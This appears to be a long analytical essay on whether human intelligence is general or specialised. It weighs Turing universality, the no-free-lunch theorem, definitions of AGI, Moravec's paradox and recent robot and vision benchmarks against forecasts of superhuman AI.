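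A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and a universal one can run any program. A person with enough paper and patience can do the same by following a program's instructions one at a time. Hassabis relies on this idea when he calls the brain an approximate Turing machine, and Elon Musk has sided with him.

Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that the comparison is accurate, but their main reply is that it is irrelevant, because brains have finite memory, time and attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose a chess program performs 10⁹ operations to choose a move. Carlsen could in theory find the same move by doing the operations on paper, but at one per second he would need about thirty years, far longer than a chess game allows.

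The Turing sense of "general" is also too easy to satisfy. The 6502, a 1970s microprocessor, could run any program given enough memory, and nobody thinks it is intelligent. Besides, Hassabis's claim is about learning, which requires finding the right program from limited data. That is much harder than running a program somebody else has written.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Hassabis and his critics both cite the no-free-lunch theorem as a reason why finite systems must specialise. In the version David Wolpert proved in 1996, every learning method gets 50% of unseen cases right, averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems.

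To see why, suppose mushrooms differ only in color (red or brown) and pattern (spotted or plain). That makes four kinds. Each kind is either safe or poisonous, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules for which kinds are safe. A forager knows whether three of the kinds are safe and has to guess the fourth.

| Kind of mushroom | If red ones are poisonous | If only plain red ones are |
|---|---|---|
| Plain brown | Safe | Safe |
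| Spotted brown | Safe | Safe |
| Plain red | Poisonous | Poisonous |
| Spotted red (unknown) | Poisonous | Safe |

Only these two of the 16 rules fit what the forager knows. A sensible forager guesses that all red mushrooms are poisonous, and a contrary one guesses that the spotted red kind is safe. Each is right under one rule and wrong under the other. There are eight possible sets of results for the three known kinds. Each set leaves two rules, and any guess is right under one of them, so every forager guesses correctly under exactly 8 of the 16 rules.

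The sensible forager does better only if simple rules are more common in the world than complicated ones. The theorem gives all rules equal weight, which rules out this advantage.

Goldfeder and colleagues conclude from the theorem that no method can be best at everything, so a definition of AGI that covers every computable task is not feasible. They also argue that if a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. This argument doesn't follow from the theorem, which holds even for a learner with unlimited energy. It also assumes that work on one task contributes nothing to the others, but a child who has learned to count apples doesn't have to learn again to count chairs. Goldfeder and colleagues do accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but they note that it can also hurt, because tasks may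 compete for the same parts of a network.

### Counting the functions a brain can't hold

LeCun's other mathematical argument concerns the number of possible problems. Think of a problem as a function that assigns a yes or a no to every combination of inputs. With 100 yes-or-no inputs, the count goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a brain stores 10¹⁵ bits, about one for each synapse at the top of the usual range. Its memory then has 2^(10¹⁵) possible states, so it can pick out at most that many functions.
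2. A hundred yes-or-no inputs have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.
3. A function may give either answer to each combination, so there are 2^(2¹⁰⁰) functions.
4. Writing down a function chosen at random takes about 1.3 × 10³⁰ bits, which would fill the memories of more than 10¹⁵ brains.

Written as a decimal, the share of these functions that a brain can represent has about 4 × 10²⁹ zeros after the point before the first nonzero digit. LeCun's version has far more inputs. He treats the optic nerve as a million one-bit fibres and asks what share of the functions of a million bits the visual cortex could compute. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) uses the same calculation to show that specifying a random function of more than 260 inputs takes more bits than there are atoms in the universe.

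The arithmetic is correct, but it also applies to machines. A brain with 10¹⁵ bits could store any function of up to 49 yes-or-no inputs, and a computer with a million times as much memory would raise that limit to only 69. So the argument shows that people are not universal, but it gives no reason to think that they are more specialised than machines.

It doesn't explain Carlsen's limits either. Chess is far from a random function, since its rules fit on a page and ordinary programs play it extremely well. People can represent the game, but they play it worse than computers because they search more slowly and remember less.

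### Why the missing functions may not matter

Nearly all the functions in LeCun's count have no pattern, so knowing a million of a function's outputs would not help anyone predict the next. Being unable to represent such functions matters little if real problems are seldom like them.

Lin and colleagues argue that real problems are very different from arbitrary ones. A photograph with a million pixels in 256 shades of grey could take any of 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms. An arbitrary rule for telling cats from dogs would need a separate probability for each possible image. Yet neural networks with only thousands or millions of parameters tell them apart quite well.

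Their explanation comes from physics. Things mostly affect their neighbours, the same laws hold in different places, and only a few quantities usually interact at once. These regularities greatly reduce the number of terms a formula needs. For the hundred yes-or-no inputs, an arbitrary formula has 2¹⁰⁰ terms. A formula in which at most two inputs interact has 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051. If up to four can interact, it has about 4 million, which is still easy to store.

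Networks with many layers also suit problems that build up in stages. Lin and colleagues prove that multiplying n inputs in a single hidden layer takes at least 2ⁿ neurons, or about a million for 20 inputs. Multiplying them two at a time over several layers takes about four neurons per multiplication, or fewer than a hundred for the same 20 inputs. In their view, the data people care about and the functions networks handle well are both tiny subsets of what is possible, and the two subsets are remarkably similar.

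*DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) objects that simple physical laws do not by themselves explain why a network can recognise a dog from pixels. The network also has to find statistical regularities that hold across pictures of dogs, whatever their details.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, looked for such structure directly. They used Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of bits. A random string almost never has a program much shorter than itself, and the chance of saving 20 bits or more is at most one in 524,288. But they were able to use trained networks to compress most of the labels in real tables and image collections to well below the size that random labels would need. GPT-3 also assigned higher probabilities to simple number sequences than to complicated ones.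 Even untrained language models with random parameters were biased toward simple patterns.

In his interview, LeCun imagined a device that scrambles the fibres of the optic nerve in a fixed but random way. He was certain that the visual cortex could not cope, because neighbouring points in a scene would reach distant neurons that have no connections with each other. In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues gave a somewhat similar problem to convolutional networks, which were designed for images and also combine neighbouring pixels first. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, and turned each row into a picture with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels had no special relation, but the networks still learned to make good predictions.

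LeCun may still be right about vision. A row of a table has far fewer entries than an optic nerve has fibres, and much of what people see depends on which points are close together. But the experiment shows that a learner designed for one kind of problem can be useful for very different problems.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should not be used to decide how specialised a learner needs to be. This seems right, but researchers collect datasets on problems that people have thought of, so their data would miss the blind spots LeCun describes. The evidence therefore shows that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, but not that all useful problems do.

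Many blind spots are probably harmless. In LeCun's own example, people can know the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, but not the motion of every molecule. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and someone pumping up a tyre can ignore how each one moves.

People are also bad at some problems that have plenty of structure and are useful to solve. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, statistical inference with very many variables, and detailed models of complicated mechanisms. Machines have similar weaknesses. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a transformer does a limited amount of computation for each input and fails at some problems with short, simple solutions. So the case for human specialisation rests on particular weaknesses, which researchers have to find and measure, and hardly at all on the immense number of random functions.

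### Generality as a matter of degree

If no finite learner is general without limit, generality comes in degrees, as *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) proposes. Chollet's definition of intelligence also allows for degrees. He defines it as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a stated scope of tasks, accounting for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from those it has already met.

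Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. They would score the same on a test of skill, but Chollet would consider the faster learner much more intelligent, unless its programmers had built in knowledge of the game. He argues that with unlimited data or built-in knowledge, developers can give a system as much skill as they like without making it any better at learning.

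Chollet thinks the human mind is probably somewhere between a collection of special-purpose programs, as some evolutionary psychologists hold, and a blank slate that can turn any experience into any skill. In his view, human intelligence is general only within a human scope. He therefore recommends comparing AI with people, and designed a set of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to do so. The puzzles assume only knowledge close to what people have from birth. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that they may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

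Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had tried to do without the human reference point in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They give a system, π, the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment, μ. V is the total reward the system can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. The score therefore depends mostly on simple environments. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, while one that takes 30 bits has about a billionth.

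The no-free-lunch theorem applies when every problem counts equally, so it doesn't apply with these weights. The weights also weaken Goldfeder and colleagues' objection that no finite system could be strong in so many environments, because a system can fail in nearly all of them and still score well if it does well in the simple ones.

The measure has other problems. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a computer can only approach the exact value, which makes a practical test hard to build. An environment's complexity also depends on the programming language used to describe it, so the choice of language can favour one system over another. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the principle behind the weights, Occam's razor, which says to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the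 data. For now the measure is more useful for clarifying what "universal" means than for ranking people and machines.

### Limits that shape a mind, and a claim of no limits

Griffiths's three limits suggest a different kind of specialisation. He uses limited time to explain why people learn quickly from few examples, limited computation to explain why they break large problems into manageable parts, and limited communication to explain why they depend on language and teaching.

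On this account, people are fitted to a set of constraints more than to a list of ancestral subjects such as hunting or finding a mate. This helps explain how the same minds could take up chess and physics. LeCun and Hassabis could also each be partly right, since people could be very general in subject matter and quite specialised in scale. A physicist can learn about almost any part of nature, but can't read a million papers or keep a thousand variables in mind.

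David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, makes a stronger claim for people than Hassabis does. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that any being could understand. He reasons that a universal computer can run any program, and that people can extend their memory and speed with paper and machines. He concludes that a superhuman AI might think faster and remember more, but that people could in principle understand any idea it had.

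If Deutsch is right, people could eventually conceive of the problems that LeCun calls inconceivable. This seems hard to test, because something that people can't explain today might be beyond them or might just need more work. Deutsch's claim also tells us little about human-level general intelligence, which depends on how well a system does tasks. By his standard, people can understand a proof that would take a person ten thousand years to follow, but a machine that could follow it in a day would still have a decisive advantage.

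### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to give up AGI as a goal and aim for what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. This means a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. Its measure is the speed at which it acquires new skills. They think the existing definitions of AGI fail for various reasons:

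| Definition | Objection by Goldfeder and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Inconsistent, because human abilities are not general |
| Achieving goals in a wide range of environments (Legg and Hutter) | Not feasible with finite resources |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Not assessable, because the set of tasks keeps growing |

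Their own goal has some of the same faults. Someone has to choose the tasks used to measure how fast a system learns new ones, just as with a test of performance. They include tasks outside the human range only if they are useful, but don't say what counts as useful. And a system that could learn every human task better than people would be a more general learner than any person, even if its designers avoided calling it general.

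They argue for specialisation, saying that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. In their view, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well because its designers concentrated on that task. They expect a system that also had to fold laundry to be worse at proteins, unless it contained specialised parts.

That exception weakens the argument considerably. If one system with specialised parts can do both jobs well, it counts as a single system in any test of human-level general intelligence. One learning method could also train two separate specialists. The slogan may be good engineering advice where money and computing power are limited, but today's language models already write software, translate and prove theorems, so the disadvantages of breadth seem smaller than the slogan implies.

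### Two opposite conclusions about machines

If LeCun is right that human intelligence is specialised, one might infer that human skills will be hard for machines to match, because evolution had so long to refine them. This is a common explanation of Moravec's paradox, the observation that seeing and moving are often harder for machines than calculating. But one might equally infer that the human level is no special barrier. If the human mind is one design among many, and its limits come from the size of the skull and the length of a life, there is no obvious reason for machines to stop improving when they reach the human level, and chess programs kept improving after they reached it.

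Specialisation alone supports neither conclusion. Both also depend on how hard it is to reproduce the fit between human minds and human-scale problems by other means. A close fit can be easy to copy. A locksmith can duplicate a key in minutes, even though the key fits its lock precisely.

Whether human skills stay out of machines' reach depends on whether engineers can supply whatever fits people to human-scale problems, at a reasonable cost, with more data, more computation or better methods. In chess, fast search was an adequate substitute for everything that Magnus Carlsen knows. Only experience with machines on everyday tasks can show whether there is a comparable substitute for what a person uses to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen or to work out why a colleague has gone quiet.

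## Are the skills evolution shaped longest the ones machines find hardest?

Moravec's paradox is Hans Moravec's observation, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's ability to see and move was difficult or impossible. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, an essay on AI progress, quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's shorter version: "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard".

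According to the same essay, the paradox is a matter of degree. A cheap phone can multiply more pairs of thousand-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. The best chess programs also beat everyone, but by a much smaller margin, because chess depends partly on recognising patterns, which brains do reasonably well.

Moravec argued that natural selection has had far longer to improve sight and movement than abstract reasoning, so engineers should find the older skills harder to reproduce. If he was right, machines could surpass people at theorem proving and still lag behind them on the many human-scale problems that need eyes and hands.

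### From the genome to the plumber

Age cannot be the whole explanation, according to Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, an article for Epoch AI. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. Erdil offers a fuller account, which he calls speculative:

1. The genome is too small to store the brain's connections. At one byte per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses hold 100 terabytes. Erdil puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes, or one byte for every 250,000 synapses. Genes can specify the brain's layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, but each person has to learn the rest.
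2. So evolution improved the learner, not its stored knowledge. Leading AI systems use at least as much computation as a brain, and far more data. If their learning methods were as good as the brain's, they would already be superhuman, so the brain must have better methods for some tasks.
3. Those tasks should be ones that are old and that also mattered a great deal to survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication is old, but a gifted communicator gains little among animals that cannot understand. The reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too recent.
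4. Skills that evolution has refined this much vary little between people. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as a neighbour's, but one mathematician can be ten times as productive as another. People judge difficulty by how far the best performers stand above the average, so they think chess is hard and walking is easy.

The genome argument is the strongest part. Cotra's forecast put the genome at nearly twice the size Erdil did, but both figures are more than 100,000 times too small. The argument also limits Griffiths's comparison of evolution with pre-training, because pre-training sets every parameter in a network and the genome is too small to store that many.

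The third step is weaker. Evolution might have found a nearly ideal design for some skills early, in which case the extra time added little. Erdil doubts this mainly because AI is still bad at some of these skills, but his account is partly meant to explain that weakness.

Practice could also explain much of the fourth step. Nearly every adult has spent tens of thousands of hours seeing and moving, while very few have spent that long on algebra. Erdil tries to allow for this by comparing people with equal training time, but almost nobody has practised chess for as long as everyone has practised seeing.

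### Two years of predictions

In December 2024, Erdil used this account to predict which work AI would automate sooner and which later. Two years on, the order looks right, although some of his predictions are hard to score:

| Work | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract parts of mathematics and science | Early | Correct for mathematics, where AI has solved famous open problems |
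| AI research | Early | Probably correct, though researchers dispute the size of the speed-up |
| Software engineering | Early | Correct for much of the coding, less clear for the whole job |
| Novels, music and digital art | Early | Hard to score without an agreed test |
| Parts of senior management | Early, mostly as help for managers | Too soon to score |
| Car repair, plumbing and surgery | Late | Correct so far |

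*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the machines' early successes, including a gold-medal performance at the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams; the Navier–Stokes result; and a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. Machines have made much less progress in the manual trades. The most impressive robot demonstrations involve tasks that take a person several minutes at most, while rebuilding a car's engine takes hours, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026).

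This is a good record, but it is weak evidence for the evolutionary part of the account. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* reports that early reasoning models could already solve about a quarter of the problems on two exams written to stump specialists. Someone who knew nothing about evolution could have produced almost the same list by extending such trends, or by noting which jobs produce plenty of text to train on.

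### Robots in factories, simulators and homes

Robots do best at repetitive work in a place people have arranged for it. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest model for turning camera images and instructions into movements. The company tested it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle needed. It succeeded 96% of the time. The company describes the test as a pilot, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026).

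Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the remaining 4% of attempts, or one in 25, to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Carolina Parada, the head of robotics, says that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many different tasks. The factory result is therefore a poor predictor of how the same robot would do in a kitchen.

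DeepMind's figures for the previous version show how much success can differ between similar tasks. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, 44% of attempts to tie a rubbish bag, and 32% of attempts at a dustpan task. DeepMind says that success rates in its laboratory tests are now 30 to 100% higher, depending on the task. Even if the dustpan rate has doubled to 64%, the robot would still fail more than a third of the time.

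Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested a broader set of skills. Nine language models wrote and ran code to control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten household and industrial tasks, and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts at each task, with a different room, lighting and layout every time.

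The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and the next best, Claude Fable 5.2, in 43. Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing any packages. But in 90 attempts, the nine models together put only five dishes in a dishwasher rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

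Grasping was the main difficulty. Laurente-Ticong notes in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that in every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers around it. The models' success at walking is less impressive than it looks, because a separate controller kept the robot balanced. Language models mostly failed when Anthropic let them control a robot's joints directly.

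Unfamiliar homes are harder still. BEHAVIOR-1K is a set of 1,000 household chores in simulated homes. Bug.hr's *Humanoidni roboti ne uspijevaju dovršiti skoro 90 posto kućanskih zadataka* reports that the best system completed only 12.4% of them, citing Stanford University's annual AI Index. On RLBench, a more controlled simulation, the success rate rose from 48% in 2022 to 89.4%, according to ZDNet Korea's *똑똑한 휴머노이드 로봇, 가사노동은 초보…"집안 일 성공률 12%* (2026).

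These household figures date from spring 2026 and come from simulated homes, so today's best robots may do better or worse in real ones. The top score was higher on RoboChallenge, which tests real robots on a much shorter list of 30 everyday tasks. Its leading model succeeded 50.33% of the time in January 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026).

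### Seeing without a body

Machines also make surprising mistakes about pictures, even though interpreting them takes no physical dexterity. Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam from 544 questions that most people find easy. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

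Researchers started with questions that at least one of five models had answered wrongly at least once in four tries, then wrote close variants of each. Of the 18 models they tested on the finished set, the top five got 96 to 98% right on a single try. Those five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Giving a model more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text.

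Most of the fall from about 97% to 86% could come from requiring several correct answers, rather than from trouble with the variants in particular. A model that answers 97% of questions correctly and makes its mistakes at random will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. Consistency still matters to anyone who wants to leave a machine to work alone.

Kelly and colleagues also chose their starting questions because models had failed them, so the exam shows where models make simple mistakes, not how well they see in general. *HumanSightBench* (2026) includes only questions that people can reliably answer, whether or not models can. Its 2,876 questions range from reading text in images to tracking moving objects, and models had consistent weaknesses on them too.

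Machines do better than people on other visual tests. *FlowBench* (2026) compares people and models on spatial questions about real scenes, including how a movement would change them. On questions about relations, such as which object is closer to another, GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% and people 87.2%. On questions with a distance threshold, such as how many objects are near a given one, Astra scored 85.6% and people 71.3%. People did much worse when the movement changed the answer, and often answered as if nothing had moved. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is approximate.

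Erdil could reply that evolution shaped vision for reaching and walking, not for judging distances in a picture. That is plausible, but it makes his account harder to test. Sight is ancient and essential to survival, yet according to these results, a machine can beat people at some of the things sight is for. Erdil would need to specify in advance which parts of vision evolution refined most.

### Evolution, or a shortage of data?

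Many robot builders have a simpler explanation for their slow progress. In The Straits Times' *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask*, Xinrui Bi of the robot maker AgiBot blames a lack of data. Language models learned from text people had already written, but nobody had kept comparable records of how hands move and what they feel. Companies are now filming people cooking at home or working in a textile workshop.

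Robots have already learned some physical tasks by training on more data. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of challenges for these robots said he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence got robots to do both using only cameras, by training on more demonstrations. In this method, a person operates the robot by remote control hundreds of times, and a model learns to imitate the recordings.

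Robots' progress in running counts against the evolutionary account. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in under nine seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's world record. The best time a year earlier had been more than 20 seconds. Yet Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, says that picking up a Coke can is still very difficult for a robot. Animals were walking and running hundreds of millions of years before any had hands like ours. If a skill's age and importance to survival determined how hard it is for machines, running should have been harder to copy than handling objects.

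The amount of practice robots can get fits this order better. A simulator can give a robot millions of practice steps on a flat track, but it is much harder to simulate how cloth folds or how a wet plate slips. Fung (2026), in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box*, adds that a track is predictable and its finish line stays put, while a T-shirt changes shape whenever someone picks up a corner. Sprinting is also only a small part of what legs do. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that engineers at Fauna Robotics found their robot could walk on almost any surface but tripped on a textured, extremely high-friction carpet.

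Hardware explains some of the remaining difference, and remote control helps show how much. If a person can do a task using a robot's own cameras and hands, the hardware is good enough for that task. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at an event in 2024, but people seem to have been steering them. Understanding AI concludes that the robots had adequate hardware for the job but inadequate software.

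The software that connects a model to a robot can matter as much as the model. In an experiment Laurente-Ticong describes, Astra controlled robotic arms that had to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. With controls that let it adjust the speed and send several commands at once, the same model succeeded in all 10 attempts and took a median of 4 minutes.

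The mistakes about coffee mugs are harder to explain by data or hardware, because the internet is full of photographs. The relevant data could still be scarce, since few captions mention which mugs are steaming. So these mistakes are some evidence for Erdil's view, but not decisive.

Erdil already expects large amounts of data to make up for worse learning methods, so showing that robots become skilful with plenty of data would not be enough to separate the explanations. A better test would measure how much more experience a machine needs than a person to reach the same skill. If evolution gave people especially good methods for old skills, this ratio should be much larger for handling objects than for newer skills such as language. If robots lag only because they lack data, the two ratios should be similar.

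A rough calculation shows how large such a test would have to be:

1. Large language models read at least 10,000 times as many words as a person meets by adulthood.
2. A five-year-old has been awake for about 22,000 hours.
3. Ten thousand times that is 220 million hours, or 25,000 robots practising day and night for a year.

The robots would need hands that a remote operator could use well, and a wide range of objects and rooms. If they then handled unfamiliar things as well as a five-year-old, a shortage of data would be enough to explain why robots are clumsy now. If they remained clumsy, that would be strong evidence for Erdil's account. Nobody has run this experiment, but the race to collect data may come close to doing so.

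For now, the data explanation accounts better for which physical skills machines have mastered, though evolution may still explain why a child needs so little practice to learn them. If both are true, evolution gave people a head start that machines can overcome with more experience.

### Can thinking be separated from moving?

Whether failures at laundry count against human-level general intelligence depends partly on whether physical skill can be left out of the definition. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that it can. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she calls it a fallacy to assume that intelligence is all in the brain, and cites research suggesting that human thought depends on the body that perceives and acts.

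In machines, reasoning and physical skill are partly separate. On RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated robot tasks, GPT-6 Astra did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. It struggled with precise movements, such as inserting tubes into a rack. Understanding Robots reports that the best specialised robot models had the opposite strengths. Language models can also prove theorems, though they have never had a body.

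Robots' Last Exam, which appeared on November 28, 2026, tests the separation more directly. Its 16 simulated jobs each require many steps, such as preparing a drink in a café. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* (2026) reports that the best model finished five jobs when it controlled free-floating grippers, but none of the nine models finished any when they had to control a robot with a body and two arms. Controlling a body clearly made the work harder, but the best model still failed 11 jobs without one. It did better on short, separate tasks, completing 46 of 80, so part of the difficulty lay in keeping track of a long job.

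Mitchell's doubt is more convincing for skilled manual work, where people often think by handling things. Someone folding a shirt shakes it to find the sleeves, and a plumber learns how tight a joint is by turning it. A purely cognitive test of plumbing would have to include a description of how the joint feels, even though judging that is part of a plumber's skill.

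## Does beating people at narrow tasks lead to beating them at nearly all?

Machines now beat people at chess, some kinds of mathematics and some judgements about pictures. People who doubt that humans will keep an advantage on human-scale problems often argue from these victories that the list will grow until it covers nearly everything.

### From possible to probable

AI Impacts set out a careful version of the argument in 2022. It concluded that people will very likely build superhuman AI at some point, meaning AI that matches people at virtually every task and far exceeds them at some. The argument has ten steps, which reduce to seven claims:

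| Claim | Tasks it concerns |
|---|---|
| 1. Human-level ability is physically possible, because people have it | Nearly all |
| 2. Brains are not near the limits of performance | Particular tasks, such as Go |
| 3. Machines have advantages of speed, size and copying | Tasks where those advantages help |
| 4. If such a mind is physically possible, engineers can probably build one | Nearly all |
| 5. Today's AI already does many humanlike tasks to some standard | Particular tasks |
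| 6. AI that could do most human work would be extremely valuable | Nearly all |
| 7. Developers therefore have strong incentives to build it | Nearly all |

The first claim rests on the whole population of human brains rather than any single one. On the second, AI Impacts accepts that people are already close to the limit at some things, such as playing tic-tac-toe, which they can do perfectly, or choosing lunch from a menu, where nobody could get much more value. But a machine might still do these things faster or more cheaply, and games like Go leave plenty of room for improvement. On the third, nerve signals travel at a few hundred metres a second and optical signals at up to 300 million. Engineers can also copy a trained system, which is impossible with a skilled surgeon.

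The fourth claim needs some defence, because not everything that is physically possible is feasible to make. The water in Niagara Falls is in some exact arrangement at every moment, yet no engineer could recreate the arrangement from ten minutes ago. AI Impacts sees no sign that building an intelligent machine would require that kind of precision. It is less sure about incentives, since a developer might not capture the value it creates, or might face social or legal consequences.

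Victories at narrow tasks support only the second and fifth claims. They prove that machines can beat brains and that current methods produce some humanlike skills. From this, AI Impacts infers that reaching the human level at those tasks probably doesn't take radically different methods. The inference doesn't extend to tasks at which machines still fail completely. The argument therefore strongly supports the possibility of superhuman AI, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that today's victories lead to it, and no estimate of when it would arrive.

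AI Impacts also counts a set of AI systems as human-level if together they match people, so a thousand specialized systems would qualify. On that definition, beating people at one narrow task after another would lead to human-level AI, provided that someone builds a specialized system for every task. This could work for stable tasks such as reading scans, but not for a new task that has to be finished within days.

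### Rising water

Hans Moravec illustrated the same expectation in his 1998 paper on computer hardware. He described human skills as a landscape, with arithmetic and memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social skill on the peaks. He compared the ability of computers to water that floods the lowlands first and keeps rising.

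If the same advances improve machines at every task, then beating people at the easier tasks is a good sign that machines will eventually beat them at the hardest ones. But engineers might instead be solving one task at a time, each with its own method. Success at one task would then be weak evidence about the next.

Chess programs fit the second description. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, observe that the best chess program could not navigate to city hall, and that a self-driving car shown a chessboard could not make a legal move. Searching through millions of moves requires exact rules and a clear winner, and everyday activities such as cooking or meetings lack these.

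Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts language models with AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go but could do nothing else. Models trained only to predict the next word of web text overtook programs built for particular language tasks. The objection that early victories used methods that don't carry over to other tasks is therefore much stronger against the AI of 1997 or 2016 than against today's.

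The list of victories is also a biased sample, because developers can most easily train systems on tasks that a computer can score, such as proofs and code, and these tasks also make convenient benchmarks. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Melanie Mitchell quotes the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that the easier a task is to measure, the less likely it is to resemble complicated professional work. She also recalls that in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously be better within five years. Ten years later, she writes, AI has not replaced any radiologists, and there is a serious shortage of them.

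One way to reduce this bias is to start from a list of jobs instead of a list of benchmarks. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, took 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and gave realistic examples to 41 language models. People with experience of the work graded the results. They thought a manager would accept the results without edits in 60% of cases, and rated them better than an average worker's in 27%.

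The models' success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that would take a person ten times as long. Newer models had improved by roughly the same amount on short and long tasks. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a rising tide. They contrast it with crashing waves, in which models suddenly go from failing to succeeding at a narrow group of tasks.

The result supports Moravec's picture for work done in text. However, the researchers first limited the catalogue to tasks where GPT-4 estimated that a language model would save at least 10% of the time, so the result leaves out tasks where models were expected to help little or not at all. A 60% success rate is also well short of beating skilled people.

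### One score for many tests

If abilities rise together, a single number should predict how well a model does on many different tests. Ho and colleagues, who used such a number to estimate algorithmic progress, calculated it from 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 benchmarks. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which determines how quickly scores rise around that difficulty:

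score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, is the reference point for the scale, with its difficulty set to 0 and its slope set to 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, so the formula predicts a score of 83% on WinoGrande. GPT-5, at 2.65, should score 93%.

A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. No model has to take every test, because models that have taken several tests link those tests to each other. Similarly, chess players who have never met can have comparable ratings because they have played some of the same opponents.

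The formula fits well. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, it scores 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 0.81 on those with more than 40. These scores are somewhat inflated because the same results were used to calculate the capabilities. A harder test was to predict time horizons, the lengths of task that models can complete. The capability score predicted them with an accuracy of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks.

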